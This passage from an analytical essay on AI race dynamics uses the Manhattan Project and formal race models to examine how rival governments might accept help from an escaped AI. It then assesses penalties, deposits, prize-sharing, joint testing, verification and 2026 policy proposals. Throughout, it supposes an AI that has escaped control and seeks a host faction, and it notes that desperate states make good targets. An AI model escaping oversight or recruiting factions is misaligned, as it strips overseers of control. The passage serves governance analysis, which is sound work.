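Polborn uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, to illustrate the problem. In 1942 Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, heard that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would consume the oceans or the atmosphere. He later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of ending humanity, which amounts to an acceptance threshold of zero.

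According to an account Polborn quotes, Compton then decided he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

Polborn calls such a precise bound "pure fantasy". A model of the explosion predicts either that the atmosphere will ignite or that it won't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have the right model. Bomb designers sometimes used the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. Polborn suggests that 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit, might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk.

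The physicists didn't agree with one another either. Hans Bethe was convinced there was no danger. On the drive to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle, and that the chance of a miracle was about 10%.

An outsider who knew only that the test went ahead couldn't tell whether Compton had a low estimate of the risk or a high threshold for accepting it. His threshold had risen from zero, and his estimate may have been far too confident. Competition with Germany probably made the project's leaders more willing to take risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The atmosphere did not ignite, but one safe test is almost no evidence about whether the risk was three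 in a million or 1%.

### What rivals know about each other

The effect of extra rivals also depends on what they know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if a rival's success is as good as its own to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

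The table shows the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5. A team can easily make up for a lack of skill by cutting corners when *μ* is low, but skill matters more as *μ* rises.

| *μ* | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

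Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous or leave the danger unchanged. They reduce the danger only when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind, which is more likely with five teams than with two.

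Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be dangerous, but this depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. In their model, learning each other's capabilities can lead both states to take more care over safety if they turn out to be far apart, or less if they turn out to be close. Public information is safer on balance than private information, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

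These results concern information about rivals' capabilities. Evidence about the AI's danger also corrects errors of judgment, an effect that neither model includes. A government could publish its safety tests without revealing how close it is to overtaking a rival, although a detailed report on what an AI can do might reveal both the danger and the government's position.

A faction's position in the race also affects how tempted it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, if it is far behind or the rivalry is only moderate. If the rivalry is bitter and the state is close enough to have a chance, it cuts corners to win. A faction in that position would be a good target for an AI looking for a host.

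### Penalties, deposits and shares of the prize

Rivals can make an agreement to refuse more reliable by reducing the number of factions able to accept, the errors in their estimates, or their incentive to accept. Most remedies do only one or two of these.

| Remedy | Fewer deciders? | Smaller errors? | Weaker incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | No | No | Yes |
| Liability deposits | Only if some factions can't pay | No | Yes |
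| Prize-sharing | No | No | Yes |
| Joint testing | No | Yes, about the AI | Sometimes |
| Verification | No | Yes, about rivals | Yes, if rivals comply |

A penalty of *P* for accepting lowers a faction's threshold from *B*/*L* to (*B* − *P*)/*L*. With a benefit of 3 and a loss of 100, a penalty of 2 lowers it from 3% to 1%. The chance that at least one of eleven factions accepts a 10% risk then falls from 69% to about 9%. A faction has to underestimate the risk by more before it accepts, although the penalty doesn't make its estimate more accurate. If inspectors catch only half of all acceptances, the average penalty is 1 and the chance that at least one faction accepts is about 40%. Penalties also do less to stop a faction in great need. If the help is worth 12, a penalty of 2 lowers its threshold only from 12% to 10%.

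Tan proposes that whoever deploys an AI should first put up a large deposit and lose it if the AI lacks an independent safety certificate. Only the leader pays, so the payment doesn't cancel out between rivals as the harm from a catastrophe does. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice *D*, or 2,000 in the example, to raise the value at which states race from 5.6 to 227.8, the level that is best for both together. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule would suit smaller disasters better. A deposit of 500 would still raise the value to 61.

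In the calculation, the leader pays only if there is a catastrophe, which happens 10% of the time. Under Tan's proposal, the leader would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, whether or not a catastrophe followed, so a deposit of 200 would deter as well as a liability of 2,000. That makes the idea more practical for companies. It is harder to apply to a government, because someone would have to hold the money where the government couldn't seize it. A state that expected to dominate its rivals might also decide that deploying was worth losing the deposit.

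Sharing the prize makes coming second less bad. One way to share it is a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. In Tan's example, giving the follower 20% of the prize only raises the value at which states race from 5.6 to 9.3, and giving it 40% raises it to 28. Reaching 227.8 takes a share of 48.8%, an almost equal split. A winner with overwhelming power might also refuse to hand over the follower's share, and the follower couldn't force it to.

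Even an equal split leaves the saviour premium in place. If *D* is 1,000, a state that thinks it is five percentage points safer than its rival still sees an advantage of 50 in going first, because it worries more about the rival's mistakes than about the rival's profits.

Factions can also share benefits before anyone wins. A reward for refusing lowers the threshold as much as a penalty of the same size for accepting. A reward may work better with a desperate faction, which can use aid but may not survive long enough to suffer from sanctions. The American offer of computing power in the AI Futures Project's scenario is one such reward.

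### Testing together and checking compliance

Joint testing reduces errors directly, and it could also make warnings from rivals more credible. A state that already has a powerful AI benefits if others refuse one, so its claim that the AI is dangerous may look self-serving even when it is true. Rivals are more likely to believe results from tests they helped design. But a single joint test would give them all the same errors, so separate tests with jointly published results would be safer.

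If both sides also have to meet the same safety standard, each has less reason to think it would be much safer than the other, which reduces the saviour premium. But Stafford and colleagues find that when states are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt states to use them, which offsets some of the safety gain or even reverses it.

Verification means checking whether rivals are keeping to an agreement, for example by monitoring their computers. It affects *q*, the chance that someone else will accept, but doesn't show whether the AI is safe. If reliable inspections make each faction almost certain that the others are refusing, *q* is close to 0 and the threshold returns to 3%. If inspectors instead find that a rival is about to accept, *q* is close to 1 and almost any risk looks worth taking.

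Tan describes the same danger as a "breakout". Verification keeps the race calm while neither state is close to deploying an AI, but it can set off a sprint near the end. Tan therefore recommends combining it with prize-sharing. If an AI has escaped and any government can copy it, there may be no long calm period, because a government with enough computers could accept within days. Verification would then have to work quickly.

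None of these remedies greatly reduces the number of factions that can decide to accept the AI. Restricting the supply of advanced chips could, because a faction without enough computing power can't host the AI. But the strongest rivals may still be able to host it under such controls, and a faction that expects to lose access to chips has a reason to accept while it still can.

### Where proposals stood in December 2026

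The main proposals of 2026 were about companies that build AI, not governments that accept help from an escaped AI. The proposals would still affect how many factions could accept such help, how well those factions judged the danger and what they stood to gain.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

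Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Most of what the government announced would reduce errors, but the announcement mentions no penalty for countries that stay out and no benefit reserved for those that join. A government that badly wanted an AI's help would therefore have little reason to sign or comply.

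Amodei's plan would do more to change incentives. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the US would coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself and the pace of frontier development. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

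The evaluators would reduce errors, and export controls could reduce the number of deciders. A legal speed limit on every American developer, including those that hadn't volunteered for one, would weaken the incentive to race, because no company would fall behind a domestic competitor by obeying it. The law wouldn't bind China, and export controls that stay in place whether or not China cooperates give it no extra reason to cooperate. Amodei notes that the White House has taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

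The law was still a proposal at the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

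Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Outsiders find it as hard to tell why a company calls for restraint as why it accepts, because the leading company might sincerely fear the danger, want to protect its lead, or both. Government-enforced rules would answer part of this objection, as long as the leading company didn't write them.

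Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Inspections can reduce errors, and fines weaken the incentive to release a dangerous model. The rules apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, including a foreign one, whether or not it has signed an agreement. But the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government outside the EU that ran an escaped AI in its own data centres would also have no European sales to lose or turnover to fine.
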